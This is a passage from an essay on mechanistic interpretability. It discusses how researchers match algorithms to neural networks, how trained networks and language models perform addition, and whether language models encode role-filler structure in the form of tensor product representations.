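A better reason is what the network still has to compute after the intervention. In the two-unit network, the network's own weights still have to combine p and q. In M*, the pairs have already been compared by the time D₁ and D₂ have their values, so whoever designs the intervention has to repeat that comparison to change the answer. The original circuit describes a step from B₁ and B₂ to C, but no part of M* performs that step. The description is therefore false as a mechanistic claim about M*, for the same reason that "it carries" is false of the table machine.

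### Which maps to allow

Allowing only linear maps would exclude M*, since no linear function can check whether two values are equal. Another reason to favor linear maps is that units start by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so a later layer can easily use information that lies along a direction. And as the largest Pythia model learned the name task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas a complex non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this result suggestive but say that they can't turn it into a formal argument. Even the linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

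But some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2024 paper by Róbert Csordás and others, who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a size. Suppose, for example, that A points east, B points north, and the first, second and third positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes (1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1). The eastward coordinate now holds both the first symbol and the third. To change only the third symbol to B, we have to separate the 0.01 from the 1 and get (1, 0.11). Swapping coordinates can't do that, so a researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate record of the third symbol.

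Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case in a pretrained large language model. An apparent case can also disappear when researchers choose better variables. For example, a network trained on the board game Othello seemed to represent the board non-linearly, but researchers later found a linear representation when they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by whether it was black or white.

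Another proposal is to require that the states we match to variables be natural parts of the system. This would exclude the pointer positions chosen to suit the carry rule. But a direction spread over hundreds of units doesn't look natural either, and we accept it because swapping it works. Unless we have some other way of recognizing natural parts, we can't apply this restriction without first deciding which matches to accept.

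Some philosophers want an independent theory of content to rule out some of the maps. On this view, a state can count as the carry only if there is a separate reason to say it represents a carry. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria for representation: the state carries the relevant information, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. But for inner states, use consists in causal role, and we need an alignment map to identify that role. They think even M* can meet the first two criteria if we allow complicated enough interventions. To rule out any maps, a theory of content would have to draw on something else, such as what the state was selected for during training.

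We could also penalize complex maps. Researchers faced this choice earlier with probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn the task itself. Some of them measured a probe's description length along with its accuracy. For the carrying machine, the map is as short as "switch up means carry 1". The map for the table machine has to contain the carry rule, or something equally long, to work out where to send the pointer. A map about as long as the algorithm suggests that the map itself is carrying out the algorithm. This restriction seems to me the most promising, because it would allow a simple non-linear map such as the one for onion representations. But there is no agreed way to weigh a map's length against its accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate about probes never settled the matter.

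The remaining proposal is to test the map on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues did this with the largest Pythia model, training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. On the untrained model, even complex maps now failed. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well, so the test separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. They nevertheless present the failure on the untrained model as a failure of the learned map in general.

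Testing a map on new inputs may not distinguish between two algorithms in a model that has learned the task. In the lunch networks, the objects were random vectors, so the test swaps used objects that weren't used to fit the map, and non-linear maps for the wrong algorithm still passed. The new inputs have to differ in kind from those used to fit the map, in some way that a false map is likely to fail to capture.

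### Accepting the permissive definition

Geiger, Harding and Icard are nevertheless inclined to accept the permissive definition, under which a network implements an algorithm if *any* recoding makes the match work. They understand explanation in terms of control, and we can use the match, at least in principle, to change the network's behavior in the way the algorithm predicts. If we only want to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one system at one time, they don't see what more we could ask for.

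They reply to the triviality argument by setting a higher standard for a *good explanation*. We usually see only a small sample of what a system does, we may want to know how it will change with further training, and the tasks we care about have no sharp boundaries. Suppose a child can do the same-relation task with shapes and faces. If she really uses the circuit with two comparisons, and she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to do the task with arrows too, because she only has to apply a comparison she already makes to a new kind of object. If she can't, her inner state for "the second pair match" represents sameness only within a limited range. An explanation that uses states native to the system is likely to predict such successes and failures, whereas an arbitrary recoding isn't.

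This puts the emphasis in the right place, but under the permissive definition, "this network implements that algorithm" can be true of almost any network that does the task, even though it sounds like a discovery about a particular one. The informative claim is that the algorithm explains the network well, which Geiger, Harding and Icard say depends partly on our aims. By contrast, whether the machine on the bench has a carry switch is a fact about the machine, whatever our aims are.

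They could answer that the switch matters because knowing about it lets us predict the errors it will cause if it sticks. No map for the table machine would have led us to expect those errors. If their standard for a good explanation counts predictions about damage and retraining as well as predictions about new inputs, it comes close to the ordinary meaning of a mechanistic claim. It would then be clearer to use "implements" only for descriptions that meet that standard.

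### False positives with linear maps

Allowing only linear maps wouldn't remove every false match. Aleksandar Makelov and others, including Geiger, warned in 2023 that swapping activations along a direction can change a network's output by activating a pathway the network wasn't using.

For example, suppose a network with three hidden units takes an input x, sets h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the output normally depends only on the third. On the input 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). If we take the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally and swap in the value along it from a run on the input 5, the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The same happens for any other pair of inputs, so this direction gets a perfect score as the place where the network stores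 x. But the swap changes the output only through h₂, which normally contributes nothing to it.

Sutter and colleagues report that Zhengxuan Wu and others, again including Geiger, replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they are illusions depends on the definition of causation. The three-unit network gives this reply some support. Let u = h₁ + h₂ and w = h₁ − h₂. The output is u − w + h₃, and in an ordinary run u, w and h₃ all equal x, so nothing is inactive in these coordinates. The contribution from u is as large as the one from h₃, but w cancels it. Anyone who thinks that single units have no special status can't dismiss u just because h₂ is always 0.

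Still, swapping h₁ and h₂ *together* leaves the output unchanged, however we describe the pair, while swapping h₃ alone changes it to 5. We can control the output through the direction u, but x normally reaches the output through h₃. A researcher can use either u or h₃ to steer the network, but needs h₃ to claim to have found the path the network normally uses.

Even without such pathways, a network may match more than one description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match several places in it. Having several descriptions is harmless when one is a coarser version of another, like the same-relation circuit with and without its second comparison, but it is a problem when they disagree about the steps, as the two descriptions of the lunch deal do.

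Sun and Toneva respond by asking the easier question of whether two networks share an algorithm, whatever it is. They make variants of a network by altering parts that don't affect its behavior on the task, so the variants should still run the same algorithm. Then they check whether a second network's activations are as similar to the original's as the variants' activations are. The score is 1 if the activations give no way to tell the second network from a variant, and 0 if they always do.

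They tested this on networks that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting networks, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are. On the name-completion task, earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models another. Scores averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families.

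If this works more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply what they find to a large one. But Sun and Toneva measure resemblance by how well a linear function turns one network's activations into the other's, so they too assume that the important information is linearly encoded. Two networks that ran the same algorithm, one with ordinary directions and one with onion representations, might get a low score. Even with a high score, someone still has to interpret one of the networks to identify the algorithm, and that requires deciding which maps to allow.

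## Addition in trained networks

Addition is a useful test case for claims about the algorithms networks use, because everyone agrees on the right answers and there are many known ways to reach them. Researchers have analyzed small networks trained only on addition, and have looked for the procedure inside language models that learned to add from ordinary text.

### Adding angles

The small networks learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 gives 1, because 8 is one more than 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113 and worked out a procedure from the weights of one of them. It is easier to follow modulo 7:

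1. Turn each number into an angle. A seventh of a circle is about 51.4°, so 3 becomes 154.3° and 5 becomes 257.1°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5.
2. Combine the angles using two trigonometric identities, where w is 2π/7: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is (0.62, 0.78), the cosine and sine of 51.4°. The angles really add up to 411.4°, but a full turn changes nothing, so wrapping around takes no extra step.
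3. Give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This is highest when c is 1.

The answers on either side of 1 still get 0.62. Modulo 113, the neighbors of the right answer would get 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore repeats the procedure at several frequencies, multiplying w by a different whole number k each time. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a higher frequency gives a sharper peak at the right answer but adds false peaks elsewhere. The false peaks fall in different places, so they cancel when the network adds the scores:

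| Answer to 3 + 5 (mod 7) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. The matrix that turns its hidden units' activations into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency w, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. The cosine or sine of w(a + b) explains 93–98% of the variance in the activations along these directions. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the final scores.

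Removing the ten directions from the activations raised the network's prediction error to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by guessing evenly among 113 answers. Deleting everything except those directions halved its original error. That's impressive, because deleting what a description leaves out usually makes predictions somewhat worse. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar check on networks trained to add and subtract in several artificial languages, where five frequencies were again necessary and sufficient.

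The procedure also helped to explain how the network learned. Nanda and colleagues measured its performance throughout training, both with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes through the training examples, the network memorized answers. From then until pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, although its performance on unseen sums hardly changed. After that, its error on unseen sums fell suddenly as the penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers. Most of this process was not visible in the network's outputs. However, Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, and they could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

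### The clock and the pizza

The second step needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and neural networks are better at adding than multiplying. Nanda and colleagues thought that the attention heads and hidden units together supplied the products. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59, but fixed the attention in some of them so that it couldn't help with multiplication. They concluded that the ordinary networks used the procedure above, which they call the Clock, and that the others used a different one, the Pizza.

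The Pizza starts with the same circle, then takes the point halfway between the two numbers. Modulo 7, the halfway point for 3 and 5 lies at an angle of 205.7°. The sums 4 + 4, 2 + 6 and 0 + 1 also give 1, and their halfway points lie on the same line through the center. The network only has to work out which line the point is on. This requires absolute values instead of products, and units that turn negative numbers into zero can easily compute absolute values.

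This works badly for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, since their halfway point is close to the center, where all the lines meet. The Pizza's score is therefore

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is 0.62 for 3 + 5 but only 0.22 for 2 + 6. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a fixed-attention network to a single circle, this formula explained over 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock's formula. The reduced network got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. With three circles, the network got 91.4% right, because each circle worked well for some sums on which the others were weak.

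Later work suggests that the ordinary networks weren't Clocks either. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, along with hundreds of new ones. A Clock should place every pair of numbers on the rim of a circle, but in both kinds of network, the inputs to the hidden units at a given frequency formed a filled disc of halfway points. The researchers also proved that the Clock can't arise if each hidden unit receives one wave for a plus one wave for b, with phases that meet certain symmetry conditions. Nearly all the trained networks fitted this description, so the researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

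If so, products probably fitted the activations so well because a unit that adds two waves and cuts off the negative part produces an output containing products of the waves, even though nothing multiplied them. Nanda and colleagues had tested their formula for the hidden units by replacing activations with the formula's values, which barely affected the network. But that test can't rule out another way of computing nearly the same values. Their description still holds for the circles, the frequencies and the cosine scores, all of which they had found in the weights and tested by deletion.

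*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a more general description that covers Clocks, Pizzas and plain networks without attention. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, the units at each frequency respond to a set of candidate answers, and only the right answer is a strong candidate at every frequency. A prime modulus has no factors to give exact remainders, so membership in each set is a matter of degree. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in trained networks.

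The general description is probably true of more networks because it is less specific, but Zhong and colleagues did measure a difference between the two designs. On a scale where 0 means that the score for the right answer depends only on the difference between the inputs, the fixed-attention network was at 0.17 and the ordinary one at 0.85. We can say that both networks narrow down candidates in the same way, but not that their scores for the right answer will drop on the same sums.

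### Rules of thumb and helices

A language model learns addition alongside many other tasks, so it might not use a method as neat as a circle. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argued that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They used activation patching on several models, including Llama 3, to find the components that mattered, then examined what made individual units respond. One unit might respond when the answer falls in a certain range, and another when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number.

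Suppose that for 36 + 59 one unit favors every answer from 90 to 99, another favors multiples of five, and a third favors odd numbers. None of them computes the sum, but 95 is the only answer all three favor. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the important units into types like these and knocked out the types relevant to a given sum. They concluded that an unordered combination, or "bag", of heuristics explains most of the models' accuracy. Their evidence comes from identified units and interventions on them, but "bag" is still a summary because it doesn't explain why a model has these heuristics and not others.

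The heuristics seem to depend on the numbers themselves rather than on how they are written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared how three Llama models handle arithmetic problems written in symbols, in words and as computer code. The units' broad types mostly stayed the same, although agreement was lower for finer categories and for division.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described a much more orderly method in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. At some layers, the helix for a + b, which uses nine quantities to specify a number's position, fitted the activations better than the best 27 dimensions found by a standard statistical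 method. In GPT-J, an open model, they found that layers 14–18 build this helix and layers 19–27 do most of the conversion into an answer.

They concluded from this that the models use the Clock, but they didn't know exactly how the units turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, which is the step that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. They located the numbers and the answer and changed them by patching, but "Clock" was a hypothesis about the computation between them.

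Circular representations of numbers aren't strong evidence on their own that a network uses a particular algorithm. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), many kinds of language models represent numbers with repeating patterns, but only certain training data, model designs and ways of splitting text into tokens produce patterns that let a linear classifier sort numbers by remainder. Two models' representations can therefore look alike in a frequency plot even if later layers can read different information from them.

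### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) filled in part of the missing step for Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Language models represent the months in a circle, so we might expect the model to add modulo 12, as the small networks add modulo 113. It could instead add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

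Both accounts predict "February", so Feucht and colleagues looked inside. With distributed alignment search, they found that the month and the number of months to add were both available just before the hidden units of layer 18, and the answer just after them. They then pasted the activations for the answer into an ordinary addition problem. If the model had added modulo 12, the output should have been 2. It was 14. Sums of 3 and 15, which both lead to March, also produced different numbers. The predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, came out in over 60% of cases. (The extra 100 may appear because questions about months never require the model to represent hundreds.)

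"It adds modulo 12" therefore summarizes the model's correct answers well but misdescribes how it gets them. It would also lead readers to look for the model's mistakes in the wrong step. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, pasting still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. In these cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the conversion works.

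They traced much of the addition to 28 units, about 0.2% of the layer's hidden units. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other hidden units to zero cut it only to 86%. This smaller drop came mostly from errors on large numbers, so the 28 probably leave out some units that help with size.

The 28 units fall into groups that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each active unit in a group adds an arrow to that group's circle, and together the arrows point to the sum's position on it. When Feucht and colleagues silenced only the two units in the group for 2, the model shifted probability from the right answer to neighboring numbers, because it now distinguished odd answers from even ones less reliably.

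One of those two units responds when both numbers are even. Alone, it looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but it is also part of a code for the sum. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) had suggested something similar after a small exploratory study. A unit that responds to answers with a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 could help with the last digit, and one that responds to answers from 200 to 290 could help with the higher digits.

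I think the best way to reconcile the two accounts is to say that the heuristics describe single units and the circles describe what groups of units compute together. For the same reason, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns that calling this "the addition circuit" hides several parallel computations, each of which is ambiguous on its own. But the detailed evidence comes from one layer of one model. Feucht and colleagues also had to exaggerate the circles tenfold to steer the model's answers by moving the sum around them, which suggests that later layers don't rely on the circles alone.

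### Looking for the carry

None of these accounts includes a carry, although researchers have looked for one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, used interchange interventions to test for a carry variable in a Llama model. The variable seemed to appear in the middle layers, but it was probably the tens digit of the answer.

Pasting activations from 27 + 45 into 23 + 45, as in the earlier example, can't show whether they encode the carry or the answer's tens digit, because a carry of 1 and a tens digit of 7 would both change the answer to 78. A better source is 17 + 25 = 42, which has the same carry but a different tens digit. The answer would then change to 78 if the activations encode the carry, or 48 if they encode the tens digit. A method can score well on thousands of swaps of the first kind without providing any evidence for a carry over a tens digit.

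Other studies find information about carries in models' activations without showing that the models use it. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), simple classifiers could read carries, sums and individual digits from the activations in a Llama 3 model's layers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that when a model adds several numbers, its activations for a given output digit split into strands according to the incoming carry.

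Networks can learn to carry if carrying helps them do the task. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned multiplication from examples with spaces between the digits. At those spaces, its activations formed a ring, with different positions representing different incoming carries. The paper suggests that large language models differ because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

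We would expect a model to have trouble with longer numbers if it adds small ones without a procedure it can repeat column by column. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) found this trouble in a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic. The model represented the last digits of the two inputs but hardly represented the last digit of their sum. Improving that representation didn't stop accuracy from collapsing on sums with more digits than those in training. The paper points out, though, that longer sums test whether the model can represent long numbers as well as whether it can add them, so we can't tell from the collapse which of the two failed.

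### How Claude explained its answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with a stand-in made of sparse features, traced which features contributed to the answer, and checked the tracing by changing features in the original model. They found two parallel pathways. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and produced a sum ending in 5. Later features combined the two results to give 95.

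This method needs no carry. Consecutive numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so an estimate within 4 of the true sum is always enough to pick the right number. If the estimate were off by 7, the answer would be wrong by exactly ten. A machine that carries would make the same error if its carry failed, so we could infer the wrong mechanism even from a distinctive pattern of errors.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This method is correct and gives 95, but it doesn't match the process they had traced. Anthropic suggested that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of calculating them internally.

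People do this too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior with a plausible theory of why someone would act that way, without observing the cause. Claude's explanation makes sense as a theory of how someone would add 36 and 59.

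We can't be certain that the explanation is wrong, because the tracing method captures only part of the model's computation and could have missed a carry. Lindsey and colleagues said that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the two pathways they found are enough to produce the answer, and the explanation mentions neither, so at the very least it leaves out most of what we know about the process.

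Language models can sometimes report on their inner states. In the work on a global workspace described earlier, Claude models could sometimes name a concept that researchers had planted in their activations. Those reports are better evidence than Claude's explanations of its arithmetic because they changed when the inner state changed. We could test the arithmetic explanations in the same way, by disrupting the pathway for the last digit or the one for size and checking whether the explanation changes too. If Claude still described carrying whichever pathway we disrupted, its explanation would reflect its training text rather than how it had added.

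When a model writes out its working before it answers, later tokens can depend on the carry it has written down. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses written column-by-column sums in which the experimenters can change only the incoming carry. If a column contains 6 + 8 and the written carry is 1, a model that uses the carry should write 15, while one that ignores it should write 14. "It carried the one" could then be literally true of the written calculation, even if the same model adds without carrying when it has to answer at once.

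## Role and filler structure in language models

A network can add two numbers without recording which came first, because the order doesn't change the sum. But "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words and mean different things, so a network that answers questions about either sentence has to store which animal chases which. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network can attach each element to its position.

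### Multiplying words by positions

The simplest way to turn a sentence into a vector is to add up the vectors of its words. This gives *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* the same vector. If *cats* is (1, 2) and *dogs* is (3, 1), both sentences sum to (4, 3) plus the vector for *chase*, so no later part of the network can distinguish them.

A network could instead have a separate vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", which is the table machine's solution. With 80 nouns and six positions, the network would need 480 unrelated vectors, and nothing it learned about cats as subjects would help it with cats as objects.

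Smolensky proposed another solution in the late 1980s, which he called tensor product representations. Each word has one vector, its filler, and each position has one vector, its role. The tensor product of the two, written ⊗, is a grid that contains every number in the first vector multiplied by every number in the second. If the role *subject* is (1, 0) and *object* is (1, 1), the grids are:

| | First row | Second row |
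|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Sum: "cats chase dogs"** | 4, 3 | 3, 1 |
| dogs ⊗ subject | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| cats ⊗ object | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Sum: "dogs chase cats"** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

The two sentences now have different representations, and we can recover the words from them. Subtracting the second number in each row from the first gives the subject. For the first sentence, 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which is *cats*. For the second, 4 − 1 = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1, which is *dogs*. A calculation like this recovers every word exactly, provided that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

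The full formula is

W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where f_i is the i-th filler and r_i is its role. W takes weighted sums of the numbers in the grid to produce a vector of whatever size the network uses, and b shifts the result. W and b can make the numbers look meaningless without destroying the structure, just as a rotation hid p and q in the two-unit network described earlier.

### Fitting the formula to a network

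McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks learn vectors of this form without anyone designing them to. Their first example is a small network that reverses lists, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder compresses the list into 64 numbers, and a decoder writes the output from those numbers alone. The researchers trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every test list correctly.

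They then chose a set of roles and adjusted the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output was as close as possible to the encoder's 64 numbers. Finally, they gave the decoder the formula's output in place of the encoder's and counted how often it still wrote the whole list correctly.

The result depended heavily on the choice of roles:

| Roles | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Result for list reversal |
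|---|---|---|
| Both ends | second from the left and third from the right | at least 99.98% correct in all ten copies |
| Right to left | third from the right | nearly as good |
| Left to right | second from the left | poor |
| Neighbors | between Q and Z | worse than both ends |
| None | present | poor |

Left-to-right roles are a perfectly sensible way to store a list, so their failure shows that the formula can't imitate just anything. If a network used them, its vectors would have to satisfy

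E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z),

because Q is first in both lists that contain it, S is second in both of its lists, and so both letters cancel. In a network that counts from the right, Q is third from the end of one list and second from the end of the other, so it doesn't cancel. Giving the formula more freedom doesn't guarantee success either. The neighbor scheme had 729 roles to adjust, against 21 for counting from both ends.

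McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks. Counting from both ends worked in every combination, with an average accuracy of at least 97.3%. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where input order doesn't matter. The formula without positions did reasonably well for these networks, as it should if the method detects structure instead of imposing it.

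### Seven language models

A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, so no single vector obviously represents a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vectors at the final period might represent the whole sentence. They took the activations at the period from five layers of each of seven models: GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Gemma-3-27b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12b and Qwen3-14b. For each layer, they trained a new decoder to reconstruct the preceding text.

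The decoders always reconstructed simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", even when the formula supplied the vector, with *subject*, *verb* and *object* as the roles. They typically reconstructed more than 85% of lists of nouns and more than half of complicated sentences with no wrong words. For both, the formula worked well when the roles were positions counted from both ends. Grammatical roles worked substantially worse for the complicated sentences, even when the decoder had to write out a grammatical tree. The period seems to store mainly word order.

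These decoders were new networks, so their success doesn't show that the language models themselves use the structure. To test this, McCoy and colleagues replaced activations inside GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and let the model produce its own answers. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 * 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting English sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They fitted one formula to each of 25 layers and used it to replace the activations for the parts of the prompt that varied between problems.

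Roles tailored to each task worked best. Each token's activations also had to include the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at *poet* contains *spy* in the role "subject noun, as seen from the object noun". With these roles, accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

McCoy and colleagues, however, assigned the roles themselves, by writing a program for each task that works out, for instance, which noun is the subject. When their formula replaces GPT-OSS's activations, that program does the grammatical analysis for the model. Unrestricted alignment maps have a similar problem, since the carrying attributed to the table machine was done by whoever designed the map. But the program here is much less powerful than those maps. It labels positions in the input without computing the answer,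 so GPT-OSS still has to do the multiplication or put the sentence into the passive.

### Editing one part of a sentence

If a vector is a sum of fillers in roles, we should be able to change one filler without changing the others. In the numerical example, we can turn "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase dogs" by subtracting the grid for *cats* as subject and adding the grid for *dogs* as subject. The rows change from (4, 3) and (3, 1) to (6, 3) and (2, 1), which is what the formula gives for the new sentence.

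McCoy and colleagues made edits like this to GPT-OSS's own activations, using the vectors from their fitted formulas. Unlike an interchange intervention, this doesn't require running the model on a second input. They tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and GPT-OSS gave the answer that matched the edited input 90.3% of the time on average.

Some edits changed a filler. For example, replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 * −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In the Python task, the success rate was 95% for edits that changed which function the program called.

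Other edits kept the filler but changed its role. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted *polite* as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to rewrite sentences in the present tense, these edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses, and 89.2% for prepositional phrases.

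These edits required changing the activations of later tokens too, since those also encode the earlier words. Editing only the word's own activations worked almost as well for changing fillers, but much less well for changing roles. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in that word's activations and spreads information about its position over the rest of the sentence.

One could suspect that these edits only change where a word comes in the sequence, without involving grammar. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that make the same change to the word order:

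- "The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the *popular* librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the *popular* librarian".

In both, *popular* moves from fifth place to eighth. If only word order mattered, the vector for the first edit would also work on the second sentence. But for this type of pair, each vector worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. The separation was much weaker for some relative clauses. In the worst case, the wrong vectors worked 39% and 61% of the time, compared with 98% and 100% for the right ones. So the grammatical description is better, but word order also has some influence.

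### Combinations left out of the fit

The formula could fit closely just by acting as a lookup table. With enough dimensions, it can assign an unrelated vector to each pair of filler and role, and the multiplication then adds nothing. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while fitting it. For example, the fitting data might never have A in first place, C in third place or D in fourth place, though all three letters appear in other positions. They then tested the formula on lists like A M C D Q W, which contain the withheld pairs.

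Someone who knew only the table could place M, Q and W, leaving A, C and D for the three empty places. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange them, so a guess is right one time in six. The baseline for n unseen pairs is 1/n!, or 1/24 for four pairs and 1/120 for five.

The formula did far better than this for nearly all the networks when several pairs were new. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and one kind of small network on the interleaving task. McCoy and colleagues also built a network whose encoder gave each pair an unrelated random vector, as in a lookup table. The formula fitted this network well on familiar pairs but failed completely on new ones, so the test can detect such a table.

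The formula sometimes achieved these results only with a penalty for using more dimensions than it needed. For three of the language models, adding the penalty raised the formula's accuracy on examples with five unseen pairs from 0% to 86–90%. These figures may be slightly high because they come from the data used to choose the penalty's strength, but a penalty can't create a regularity that the network's vectors don't have.

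This is close to Evans's condition for tacit knowledge, which requires a single state for each name. But it doesn't show that the network can handle new combinations, because the pairs were withheld only from the formula, and the network may have been trained on all of them. The formula's success is therefore compatible with the mistakes networks made with *hedgehog* in an unfamiliar position.

### Cleaner than the original

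Most surprisingly, at the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 96% of the complicated sentences from the formula's imitation of the activations at the period, but 71% from the real activations, even though it had trained only on real ones.

For example, suppose one number in the vector indicates the subject, with values around 1 for *cats* and around 2 for *dogs*, and the decoder learns to divide them at 1.5. In three sentences about cats, the real values are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6, so the decoder gets the third one wrong. A formula with a single vector for *cats* as subject gives all three sentences the average value, 1.0, and the decoder gets them all right.

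McCoy and colleagues conclude that the activations only approximately have a symbolic structure. The decoder learned to rely on this structure, and the formula supplies a perfect version of it. They take this as support for limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them. The results of the edits also support this view, because a true symbol system should respond correctly every time rather than 90.3% of the time.

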